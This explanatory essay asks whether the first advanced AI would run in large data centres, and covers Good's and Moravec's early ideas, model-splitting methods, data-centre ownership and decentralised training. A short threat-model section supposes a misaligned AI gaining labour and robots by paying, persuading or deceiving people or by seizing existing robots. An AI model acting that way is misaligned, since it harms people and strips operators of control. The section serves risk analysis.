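# Would the first advanced AI be a centralised computing system, and how could it get robots and resources?

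## What would it mean for an AI to be centralised, distributed or embodied?

In the study of catastrophic risk, advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). A centralised system does its computing at one site, or a few large sites, under one operator. A distributed system spreads its computing or its decisions over many sites, machines or owners. An embodied system senses and acts through a body, such as a robot's, and does most of its computing inside that body.

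One view in the field predicts that the first advanced AI will be centralised and that robots will serve it as limbs. The prediction is a chain of four claims:

1. The first advanced AI will need a great deal of hardware.
2. That hardware will stand in a few large data centres, which are buildings full of linked computers with their own heavy power supply and cooling.
3. Whatever the system learns in one place it can use everywhere, and this sharing of knowledge keeps it a single system.
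4. Robots will therefore be remote tools with little computing of their own.

The "therefore" hides some gaps. A system that fills a hall will not ride in a robot, but a smaller model might, and it might be good enough for most physical work. Machines in fifty countries could pool what they learn, while two systems in one building could share nothing, so pooled knowledge does not depend on a common address. Each claim needs evidence of its own. Someone who gave each of them an 80 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones true, would have to give the whole chain only about 41 per cent. (The 80 per cent is purely for illustration.)

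### The computing behind the claims

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very long calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the network examples, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer or an action. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run it.

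An instance is one running copy of a model. The model's weights are stored in a file, so an operator with enough spare hardware can start thousands more instances without retraining the model. They all start with the same knowledge, but anything one instance learns during a task stays with that instance unless somebody passes its notes to the others or trains the weights further.

The chips that do this work are accelerators, which are built to do the many multiplications and additions that neural networks need. The largest models do not fit into the memory of one accelerator, so a group of accelerators holds a single instance. These accelerators have to exchange intermediate results many times for every word the model produces, so the links between the chips matter as much as the chips themselves.

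Latency is the delay before a message arrives. Light in glass fibre travels roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes about half a microsecond to cross a 100-metre hall and about five milliseconds, ten thousand times as long, to travel 1,000 kilometres. Better equipment can reduce the delay, but distance sets a minimum. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Moving it takes almost four and a half hours over a link of one gigabit per second, which is a fast home connection, and 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit link. A command telling a robot to lift a box contains far less data, so the problem there is delay or a dropped connection.

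*Living Together* (2017) treats the balance between how much a mind can compute and how much it can communicate as a fundamental property of any intelligence, and uses it to reason about how machine minds are coming to differ from human ones. This balance also bears on the third claim in the chain. Many machines can easily work as one when the links between them are fast and carry a lot of data, but each has to do more of its own computing when the links are slow or carry little.

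### Hardware, agents and decisions

An engineer who calls a system distributed usually means that its machines are far apart. Researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, a field that goes back to the 1970s, mean that many agents work on a problem together, even if they all run in the same building. An agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, for instance by writing code or sending messages. In an argument about power, "distributed" tends to mean that many parties have a say. So there are three questions: where the hardware is, how many instances or agents run on it, and who decides what they do. Present-day arrangements show that the answers vary independently.

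| Hardware | What runs | Who decides | Present-day example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | One instance | One operator | A laboratory runs a single large model on its own rack of accelerators |
| One site | Many instances | One operator | A company sets thousands of coding agents to work in one building |
| One site | Many instances | Many parties | Customers of a cloud data centre each rent copies of the same model for their own ends |
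| Many sites | One model | One operator | A developer splits a single training run between two of its campuses |
| Many sites | Many instances | One operator | A company serves one set of weights from data centres in many countries |
| Many sites | One instance | Many parties | Volunteers each hold a slice of one large model and run it together over the internet, using software such as Petals |
| Many sites | Many instances | Many parties | People around the world download published weights and run their own copies |

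There is no good example today of a single instance that runs in one place and answers to many independent parties. The closest is a supercomputer that several governments own jointly, when one large job fills the whole machine.

An embodied AI can still be centralised, either in who controls it or in where its computing happens. A driverless taxi runs its driving software on accelerators in the car, so the hardware is scattered, with one instance per car, but one company chooses the weights for the whole fleet. Robots can also be scattered while their computing is centralised. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, argues in *Where Does a Robot Think* for running large general-purpose robot models in a data centre, though it grants that small task-specific programs fit easily on board.

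Who controls an AI matters for safety. The operator ordinarily does, but if the AI begins to act against the operator's wishes, the operator loses control to it, even though the accelerators stay in the same place and the number of instances does not change. Many instances of one model might also pursue the same aim without communicating, because they share weights. Counting buildings or copies therefore will not show who is in control or whether the copies share an aim.

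### Where the rival pictures came from

The ideas in the chain are old. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined researchers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and then a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate it and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. The resulting "main machines" would design low-grade robots, whose "brains" would probably sit in the main machines and communicate continually with their "bodies". This is close to the fourth claim. The film *The Creation of the Humanoids*, also from 1962, tied its robots to a central computer too, which TechRadar's *Before The Matrix and The Terminator* compares to a cloud AI service.

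Good also argued that linking the machines so they could act as one would be economical, and that they would have an advantage over human committees, whose members have to communicate through slow speech. With tight enough communication, he wrote, "it would be a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He supposed that if the first two machines arose in America and Russia, they might communicate by satellite and decide to join together. The hardware would then be on two continents, the number of agents would depend on the definition, and he wanted the United Nations to have control. United Nations control would come close to the combination that has no example today.

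Good's essay contains all four steps in some form: the high cost, the few main machines, the links that join them into one, and the robots whose brains are elsewhere. But he scattered these remarks over two pages and did not argue from one to the next. He also had people give the robots their orders, rather than the main machines. No early text is known to set out all four steps as a single argument. Good's guess of 1978 was also wrong, so his essay is better evidence of where the idea came from than of whether it is right.

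Three years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...", a definition that later writers quote. This is a higher standard than the one for advanced AI, which only has to match skilled people. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

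Good expected a big machine partly because of cost and partly because of structure. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole human nervous system might cost a hundred billion dollars, far more than he thought anyone would pay in advance. The brain also does a vast number of things at once, so he assumed the machine would be "ultraparallel", with many of its elements carrying tiny radio transmitters whose range was small compared with the machine itself. That design makes sense only for one large connected object. Good added that reliable electronic parts might need far fewer operations than unreliable neurons do, so extreme parallelism may be unnecessary. His expectation of a big machine is open to the same doubt today, because nobody knows how much of the brain's computation an artificial mind has to match.

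Researchers who started from robots arrived at a less fixed picture of the form an AI would take. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, came to the problem through trying to steer a camera-guided vehicle with a computer that took minutes to process each image. He estimated that the brain was about a million times as powerful as a typical research computer, and proposed closing the gap by linking large numbers of processors. Small computers would be of little use in isolation, so he described a network that would let every processor send a message every quarter of a microsecond and would cost no more than the processors themselves.

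He forecast that human-level thinking would first appear in about ten years, at the price of a medium-large computer, and would fall to the price of a pocket calculator 15 years later. The dates were wrong, but the argument still challenges the chain. The prediction concerns the *first* advanced AI, and a system can be centralised when it is first built but soon become cheap enough to put anywhere, so how long the centralised phase lasts may matter more than whether it happens.

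Moravec also expected minds to merge memories and borrow one another's skills until they formed a "community mind", although each would carry only part of the world's knowledge because no one could carry all of it. A reader of his later book *Mind Children* went further and wanted every robot to send what it had learned to a central database each night. Chislenko (1997), in a mailing-list reply, called this his favourite point and predicted a network of knowledge servers that would collect the robots' experiences. This is an early version of the third claim, and it works just as well whether or not the robots think for themselves.

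At the end of the twentieth century, the goal in this tradition was still a complete mind in a moving body. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted a freely moving machine with human intellect by 2040. He based his estimate of the computing it would need on the retina, whose circuitry detects edges or motion about ten million times per second. Efficient software needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second. Because the brain is some 75,000 times heavier than that patch of tissue, he scaled this up to roughly 100 trillion instructions per second. However, he planned for his next test robot to split its computing between an onboard laptop and a second computer reached by radio. Scientific American's *Robots with Their Heads in the Clouds* later extended this arrangement into a general design, with mobile networks as the nervous system between a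 "cloud brain" and robotic bodies. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, by contrast, argued that intelligence depends on having a body in the world.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, outlines. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is strongest on work that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do things that people in practice cannot do at all, and its advantage over people is roughly like people's advantage over other animals. Each form could eventually build the others, so in the long run all three can reach the same results.

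None of the three has to run in a particular place. A collective superintelligence, for example, could run in one data centre or across a million robots. Bostrom's list of digital advantages gives the centralised view some support, because digital minds can keep adding components while a brain has to fit inside its skull, and copies can share goals and, in some designs, memories. It is less clear whether adding more minds keeps adding more intelligence. The notes in *Superintelligence 5* point to the communication overhead between the parts and suggest that one fast system could do at least as well as a comparable group. In the discussion below them, one commenter claimed that significant advances per scientist had fallen a thousandfold or more between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Others answered that the easy discoveries had been made first. Neither side had data that could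 distinguish between the explanations. The engineer K. Eric Drexler later developed the many-parts picture into a model in which general ability comes from a range of separate AI services.

### What a threat model needs to know

A threat model describes what an adversary has, what it wants and what it would have to do to get it. If an AI acts against human interests, whether it is centralised, distributed or embodied determines what it has and much of what it would have to do.

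A centralised system starts with a great deal of computing power, a large electricity supply and fast network links. It has no hands, so it relies on people to replace its failed parts and on other companies to make its chips and generate its power. To acquire labour, machines and materials, it would have to pay, persuade or deceive people, or take control of existing robots. Every robot it gained would depend on a working connection, and SemiAnalysis notes that running a robot from the cloud is not an option where connectivity is poor. Embodied systems would start with hands but only a modest amount of computing in each body, so they would lack computing power and a way to act together at scale. A loose population of agents under many owners might already have access to plenty of computing power and hands, but it would still need a common purpose, or at least some means of coordinating.

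It is unclear how long a centralised system would have to operate without robots. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts noted that more than a quarter of US economic output comes from industries that rely heavily on physical labour, and asked how plausible it was that highly capable robots would follow within a few years of AI that can handle most knowledge work. The reply gave an intuition that this was plausible, based partly on recent progress in robot hardware and software. If that intuition is wrong and the robots take decades, a system in a data centre would depend on human workers until then.

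## Why are the most capable AI systems trained and run in large data centres?

Training a leading model takes far more arithmetic than a small machine could finish in any useful time. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, put the useful training speed of one large Microsoft site at about 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, the site would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations in a hundred days. A single Nvidia H100, the industry's benchmark AI chip, would need roughly 140,000 years to do the same work at the same efficiency.

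Developers use many thousands of accelerators for a single job, which supports the claim that the first advanced AI will need a great deal of hardware. Whether that hardware needs to be in one place depends on how often the accelerators have to exchange data, which depends on how the developer divides the model among them.

### Three ways to split a model

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by its weights and passes the result to the next. A language model generates one word fragment, or token, at a time, and each token requires a pass through every layer.

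The simplest way to split the work of training is by data. Each group of machines holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the training examples. Each group calculates how its examples would change the weights, and the groups then average these changes so that all the copies stay identical. *GeoPipe* (2025), a design for training across distant data centres, places this exchange at the end of each training step. The exchanges are infrequent, but each is very large because it includes a number for every weight. Training a model with a trillion weights would require moving about two terabytes per step.

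Engineers can also split a model by layers. The first machine holds the bottom few layers, the second holds the next few, and so on. The later machines would stand idle while the first worked through a whole batch. To avoid this, the system cuts each batch into small pieces and feeds them in one after another, as *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) describes. Each time a machine finishes a piece, it sends a message to its neighbour.

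The third method splits the multiplication inside a single layer. Each machine then has only part of the answer, and all of them must add their parts together before any can continue. Most leading language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention block, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) counts one exchange after each block, or two per layer for every token the model generates. Training also has a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and raises the count to four per layer. *RPEG* (2026) estimates six because it assumes that the machines save memory by doing the forward pass twice.

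Large training runs combine these methods and fit them to the network. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), engineers usually keep the split within layers inside one server, where the links carry hundreds of gigabytes a second. They split the model by layers between servers, over links about a tenth as fast, and split the data using whatever capacity remains. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s this way, with a fourth method for dividing long texts. The Chinese company DeepSeek had slower links inside its servers, so it did not split within layers when training DeepSeek-V3. It split the model by layers and spread its "experts" (sub-networks, of which each token uses only a few) across 64 groups of hardware.

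Avraham and colleagues work for Pluralis Research, a company that wants to train models over the internet, so they have some interest in presenting the data centre as a barrier to entry. But their account of the network agrees with other work. *CrossPipe* (2025), which also covers training across several data centres, rules out splitting individual layers over long links. It describes spreading experts across data centres as difficult, because experts must also exchange data at every layer.

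### What distance costs

Suppose a model has 100 layers, and its operator splits every layer between two halls 100 kilometres apart. Each token then needs 200 exchanges, and each exchange has to cross the gap at least once, at about five microseconds per kilometre of fibre:

100 layers × 2 exchanges × 100 km × 5 microseconds = 0.1 seconds per token

If the halls are 100 metres apart, the same calculation gives 0.1 milliseconds. Both figures are minimums, because they leave out the switches, the arithmetic and any exchange that takes more than one crossing. Over an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the signal delay would add up to almost 17 minutes for the distant halls and one second for the neighbouring halls, and more bandwidth would not reduce it.

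The other two methods work much better. If the lower 50 layers are in one hall and the upper 50 are in the other, the data for each token crosses the gap once, from the lower layers to the upper ones, and the finished token is sent back so that the next can start. This adds about a millisecond per token. If each hall has a complete copy of the model, the halls don't need to exchange anything while the copies generate answers.

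| Way of splitting | What each machine or group holds | When it exchanges messages | Minimum delay per token over 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| By data | A whole copy of the model | Once per training step, and never while answering | None |
| By layers | Some of the layers | Each time a piece of work crosses a boundary | 1 millisecond, with one boundary |
| Within a layer | A part of every layer | Twice per layer for every token | 100 milliseconds |

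Delay therefore explains only why accelerators that share a layer must be close together. Those accelerators may fill no more than a server or a rack, so delay doesn't explain why a thousand racks would be put in the same place.

For training, the better reasons are bandwidth and maintenance. Two terabytes per step is a lot to send between cities when a step may last only seconds. The machines also work in lockstep, so one slow or broken accelerator holds up all the others. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's record of the Llama 3 run, which suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly from faulty accelerators or memory. An operator with spare machines on site can swap out the faulty one and restart from the last saved copy. (Developers do have ways of training across distant sites, at some cost in efficiency.)

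A more general argument about size applies to any thinking machine. If its parts are to act as one, each has to receive signals from the others before it takes its next step, so a faster machine has to be smaller. On this view, a planet-sized mind would be slow. At 100 steps a second, roughly the pace of a neuron, light in fibre travels 2,000 kilometres between steps. It travels only 200 metres at a million steps a second, and 20 centimetres at a billion.

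A signal can travel halfway round the world in about a tenth of a second, but to a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a person's, that would be like a wait of 100 seconds. The usual argument for a widely spread system is that a large mind need not use all its parts at every step, so compact groups could do the fast work and send each other their conclusions. This seems right as far as it goes. The cases for centralised and spread-out systems therefore lead to a similar design of tight clusters with looser ties between them. Whether to call that one mind or several is largely a matter of definition, as Good recognised in 1962.

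### Why shared hardware is cheap

The main economic reason to run a trained model centrally is batching, which means processing many users' requests together. An accelerator has to fetch each weight from memory before it can multiply by it, and fetching is slow compared with arithmetic. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it could do nearly 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one two-byte weight. Producing one token for one user takes only two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so serving a single user leaves more than 99 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

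Batching puts that arithmetic to use. The accelerator fetches each weight once and applies it to many users' tokens before fetching the next. With up to about 300 users, the extra arithmetic takes almost no extra time, so the cost per token could in principle fall almost 300-fold.

The real saving from batching users' requests is smaller, because each conversation has its own stored context, which the accelerator also has to fetch and which other users can't share. Large batches also slow down each answer, so a customer who wants very fast answers has to pay for hardware that fewer people share. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates how fast an operator can generate text at each cost per token for several popular models.

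Mixture-of-experts models need to process more requests at once to use the hardware fully. If each token uses one expert in 32, a batch of 300 gives each expert only nine or ten tokens, so the accelerator loads that expert's weights to do very little work. Using the hardware fully would take nearly 10,000 simultaneous requests.

A person running a model on a home computer seldom has 300 requests at once, and neither does a robot that runs its own model, so each fetch of the model's weights serves far fewer requests. This is a strong reason to share hardware but only a weak reason to build giant sites, because a large service can fill batches at many sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI around a billion users. If one in a thousand is waiting for an answer at any moment, their million requests could fill a batch of 10,000 at each of a hundred sites.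 An operator could also fill batches without customers by setting ten thousand instances of an advanced AI to work on a research project.

### Who owns the hardware, and where it stands

Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. This reflects arithmetic speed but not memory, so it is a better guide to training than to serving users, which is often limited by how fast chips can fetch the model's weights from memory.

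A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

No single site comes close to such a share. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centres, such as the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, each had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 per cent of the world's 15.7 million. A later Epoch AI table lists about 470,000 at New Carlisle by the end of that month, which would be 3 per cent.

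In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI owns in Memphis, was second, at about 946. The newest figures in Epoch AI's database put Colossus 2 first, with 1,246 megawatts and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects only about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

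Each site's current share of the world's AI computing power is a rough estimate, because the latest world total is older than the site figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 and expects the stock to roughly triple during 2026. If it has grown at that pace, Colossus 2 has three or four per cent of the total, and the five largest sites together have a little over a tenth. The five largest *owners* had 71 per cent a year earlier.

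It is also unclear whether computing power is growing faster at the largest sites than in the world as a whole. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. When Epoch varied its data to allow for errors, the result ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The world's total computing power roughly tripled in 2025, which is well inside that range.

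AI companies often don't own the hardware they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than three times what the largest single site then held, so its computing must have been spread over several sites. Epoch's site table lists 17 locations for Google DeepMind, from Oregon to Ohio, some of them still under construction. It lists six for Anthropic, with three owners. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2.

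Few of these sites are candidates for training a leading model. At the end of May 2026, only five sites in Epoch's table had more than 400,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch is unlikely to have missed many others that large because it concentrated its search on the largest sites. Epoch doesn't separate training sites from serving sites in the table, and it warns that the largest data centre is not necessarily the largest training cluster, since an owner can divide a site among several jobs.

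Far more places can run a finished model than can train one. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went on inference, not counting the copies of its models that Microsoft runs for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the big cloud companies all offer models from outside developers and models with public weights. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites in its database by September 2026 had an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing. Much of the rest was probably in smaller buildings.

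The claim that the hardware will stand in a few large data centres fits ownership and the training of leading models fairly well, but it doesn't fit the running of those models.

### Does scaling apply to running a model?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, argues in his July 2026 essay *All Watched Over* that if more resources are the way to more intelligence, AI systems will keep growing and will need bigger data centres. He bases this on scaling laws, the observed regularities by which models improve as developers give them more computing power and data. He contrasts this with the 1970s, when hobbyists who disliked IBM's huge machines helped create the personal computer. Few parties can afford today's largest AI systems, and Barak worries that those few, or the AI itself, could end up with most of the power.

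The argument holds up well so far for training. Developers have spent more computing on each generation of models, and the largest site has grown at the rate Barak's picture implies. The argument is weaker for a method that now makes up a good deal of training, in which a model attempts problems and developers reinforce the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI points out that generating the attempts takes more accelerator time than calculating the changes to the weights, and separate copies of the model can generate attempts without constant contact. This part of training therefore has less need for a single building.

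Barak doesn't distinguish between training a model and running it. As models get larger, the computing needed for training grows much faster than the computing needed to produce each token. Under a common rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, a developer who makes a model larger should increase its training data in the same proportion. A model with eight times as many weights is then trained on eight times as much data, which takes 64 times as much computing. Producing each token takes only about eight times as much, because each token passes through the weights once. The hardware needed to run a single instance therefore grows far more slowly than the hardware needed for the training run.

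Models now often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and operators often run many attempts at once and keep the best. Both practices push the computing needed to run a model back up, and a hard question can use a great deal of it. This increases the total demand for accelerators, but neither practice requires a larger site. A longer chain of reasoning keeps the same group of accelerators busy for longer, and parallel attempts are separate instances that can run in separate buildings. An operator can meet the demand with one enormous site or fifty ordinary ones, and will usually choose based on the price of power, land and network links.

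Barak's comparison with IBM also omits that the largest computers kept growing after the 1970s. Personal computers became useful because any given amount of computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have been getting about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the hardware cost of running a fixed model halves in under three years, even without better software. The most capable model at any time may always need a large data centre, while older models can run in smaller ones.

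Barak accepts the scaling argument in full, but he doesn't think that large data centres settle who will be in charge. He insists that people and legislators can choose against central control. That seems right. Five companies own most of the hardware, wherever it is located, so a law or contract that binds those five would reach most of the world's AI computing.

Barak also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who described AGI as "a country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase suggests many instances, each working on its own problem, and there is no technical reason for such instances to be in the same place. If the first advanced AI resembles today's models, its developer will probably train it at one of a handful of sites and could be running it at a dozen others within days, on hardware the developer already rents. However, the developer might keep the weights at one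 site for fear of theft. The AI might also have to run as a single instance so large that it fills most of a data centre, with every part constantly exchanging data, though no leading model is known to work that way now.

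## How far can one AI system be spread across distant sites?

"Decentralised training" can mean that a company links several of its own large sites with private fibre and trains one model on all of them, or that many owners, mostly strangers, pool their machines over the public internet. Distance makes both harder, but a company can use far more hardware and keeps control of the trained model.

### Linking a company's own sites

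A company would split a training run mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* cites projections that a single training cluster could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest power station in the United States can produce. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could easily take one gigawatt but that five gigawatts would "take some work".

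Epoch AI therefore designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run split between 23 data centres in the eastern United States. Each would sit beside a gas-fired power station with 300 to 800 megawatts of capacity that mostly goes unused. The station with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, runs only at times of peak demand and generates about 2 per cent of the electricity it could in a year. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the sites. Together they would hold about 3.7 million accelerators and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in a hundred days, 100 times as many as the largest training run at the time, xAI's Grok 4.

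Each site trains on a different share of the data, so the sites have to exchange their changes to the weights at every training step. This works only if the exchange takes little time compared with the step.

The length of a step depends on the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each update. Bigger batches mean fewer exchanges, but past a certain size the extra text hardly improves the update. Extrapolating from smaller experiments, Epoch AI estimates that this limit is about 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. The run would then have about 1.8 million steps, and each step must take just under five seconds for the run to finish in a hundred days. If the exchange is to add no more than 5 per cent to each step, it can take about a quarter of a second.

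A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre, which leaves most of that time for the data itself. The imaginary model has 72 trillion weights. At two bytes each, that is 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), and with the usual method for a ring, each link has to carry about one model's worth of data per exchange. Over links of 6 petabits a second:

1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second + 0.024 seconds ≈ 0.22 seconds

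Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. A link that fast would be fairly cheap on land, because most of the cost is in burying the cable, and a thicker bundle of fibre costs little more to bury. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for the cable and $120 million for switches. The total of $410 million is less than half a per cent of the $90 billion it allows for the buildings. The servers would cost another $150 billion.

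The delay and the price therefore look manageable. Reliability is a bigger worry, because in this plan all 23 sites must finish every step together. At the interruption rate per accelerator of Meta's Llama 3 run, 3.7 million accelerators would have an interruption about every 50 seconds, or every ten steps. Putting them on one campus would not help much, because faulty chips cause most of the interruptions. Long links also add some failures, which Epoch AI counts among the drawbacks.

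Some companies have already spread the training of a single model across several data centres. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training data for Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested the training of a model with 340 billion weights between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft plans a network of large sites in different regions for the same purpose, including its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Training split in this way already works over short distances, but over long distances it has only been tested or planned, and none of these projects comes close to 23 sites.

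Epoch AI expects companies to keep choosing a single campus when they can get the power. A campus needs only one set of permits, and it can run any training method that works across distant sites, as well as future methods that need constant communication. But US requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months, and utilities are reluctant to build for one enormous customer who might go bankrupt. Epoch forecasts single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and linked sites once a training run needs more than ten gigawatts. The largest sites have now passed one gigawatt, so developers will face this choice soon.

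### Training with less communication

A pool of home computers could not use the same plan. Epoch AI worked through the case of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, trained over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each machine has to send and receive a 32-bit number for every weight at every step:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per exchange

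DeepSeek's run had about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take roughly 5,000 years. The links in the 23-site design are 100 million times as fast.

The way out is to exchange less. Arthur Douillard and colleagues published the best-known method, DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication"), in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every group of machines starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
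2. Each group trains alone for a set number of steps, perhaps 30 or 500, and its copy of the model drifts away from the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference summarises everything it has learned in that round.
4. The groups average these differences and use the average to update the starting weights.
5. All of them load the updated weights and begin the next round.

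In symbols, if θ is the shared set of weights at the start of a round, θₘ is what group *m* has at the end, and there are *M* groups, then

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

new θ = θ − α × Δ

where α sets the size of the update. With α equal to one, this is just the average of all the groups' weights. DiLoCo does better than a plain average by adding momentum, which carries part of each round's update into the next.

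Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss in quality with 500 steps between exchanges. Groups can also send less data by rounding each number to fewer bits or sending only the largest changes. Each group keeps what it didn't send and adds it to the next round's changes, so that it isn't lost. Exchanging every 500 steps cuts the 5,000 years to about ten, and also sending four bits per weight instead of 32 cuts them to a little over one.

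Memory is still a problem, because every group in DiLoCo holds the whole model. A model with 671 billion weights takes up 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and training needs working memory on top of that. Each group is therefore more likely to be a server or a data centre than a home computer.

Spreading training across sites also takes more computing, because groups that work alone pull their copies of the model in different directions and some of their work is lost when the copies are averaged. Epoch AI infers from published experiments that going from one group to eight is equivalent to cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a central cluster. This estimate is only a rough guide, because nobody has tested anything near that number of groups. The extra computing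 would be a serious handicap for a volunteer project, but a company with eight or ten sites could manage it.

### Keeping a run going when hardware fails

In the original DiLoCo, the groups still have to synchronise at the end of every round, so if one is late or has broken down, the others wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026) presents a version without this wait.

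Each group of accelerators, called a "learner", has its own copy of the model, and the weights are divided into 24 fragments. A separate program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and keeps the reference copy of the weights. At each step it collects one fragment from the learners that are ready, combines their versions, and sends the result back while the learners carry on training. Learners that have processed more text count for more in the combined version. The syncer needs only one learner to be ready to proceed, though it waits a little for others if there is time. A learner that fails misses a few rounds and gets the current weights when it returns.

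The short wait worked better than a full wait or none in a test on eight learners, which used two types of Google chip running at deliberately uneven speeds. When the syncer always waited for all eight learners, the model averaged 54.4 per cent on text benchmarks, but the chips did useful work only 84 per cent of the time. When it didn't wait at all, the chips were always busy, but the score fell to 51.4 per cent. With the short wait, the chips stayed busy and the model scored 55.3 per cent.

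In their main test, Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails about every 26 seconds. Conventional training spent only 58 per cent of the cluster's time on useful work, even when it could drop the broken section and continue. Training with eight learners raised this to 88 per cent. The resulting models, each with five billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens, scored about the same. On text, the conventional model scored 69.7 and the eight-learner model 69.8. On images, they scored 59.4 and 58.6 respectively.

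The 1.2 million chips were simulated. The real experiments used thousands of chips, and the largest model had nine billion weights. Training the five-billion-weight model took about 3 × 10²² operations, on the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is less than a ten-thousandth of what training Grok 4 took.

These results are also hard to reconcile with the factor of 1.5. If eight groups waste a third of their computing, the Google models should have been slightly worse than their conventional counterparts, but they were hardly worse at all. Benchmark scores may be too coarse to show the loss. The loss may also have been smaller because Google changed how the syncer averages the learners' work, which it reports helps most when there are many learners. In either case, the loss at eight sites looks small enough that a company short of power would accept it.

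The same method lets an operator add hardware during a run. In one experiment on a small model, the team started with four learners and raised the number to 16 for half of the run's computing. Training finished in 62 per cent of the original time, compared with 80 per cent for the conventional method. A company could use this to add idle chips, including older ones, at other sites overnight. It would still be running a single job, with one reference copy of the weights.

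### Pooling machines among strangers

When the machines belong to different people, the organiser also has to deal with participants who leave without notice or send rubbish.

The company Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, an early large attempt to train one model across distant sites, and admitted only approved participants. The project trained a model with ten billion weights on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 servers with eight H100 accelerators each. Each server trained alone for about 38 minutes, then the servers spent about eight minutes exchanging results, so the accelerators worked around 82 per cent of the time.

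*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators, and at least 70 took part in total. They trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. The compression method, SparseLoCo, comes from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which also reports live runs over the internet with smaller models.

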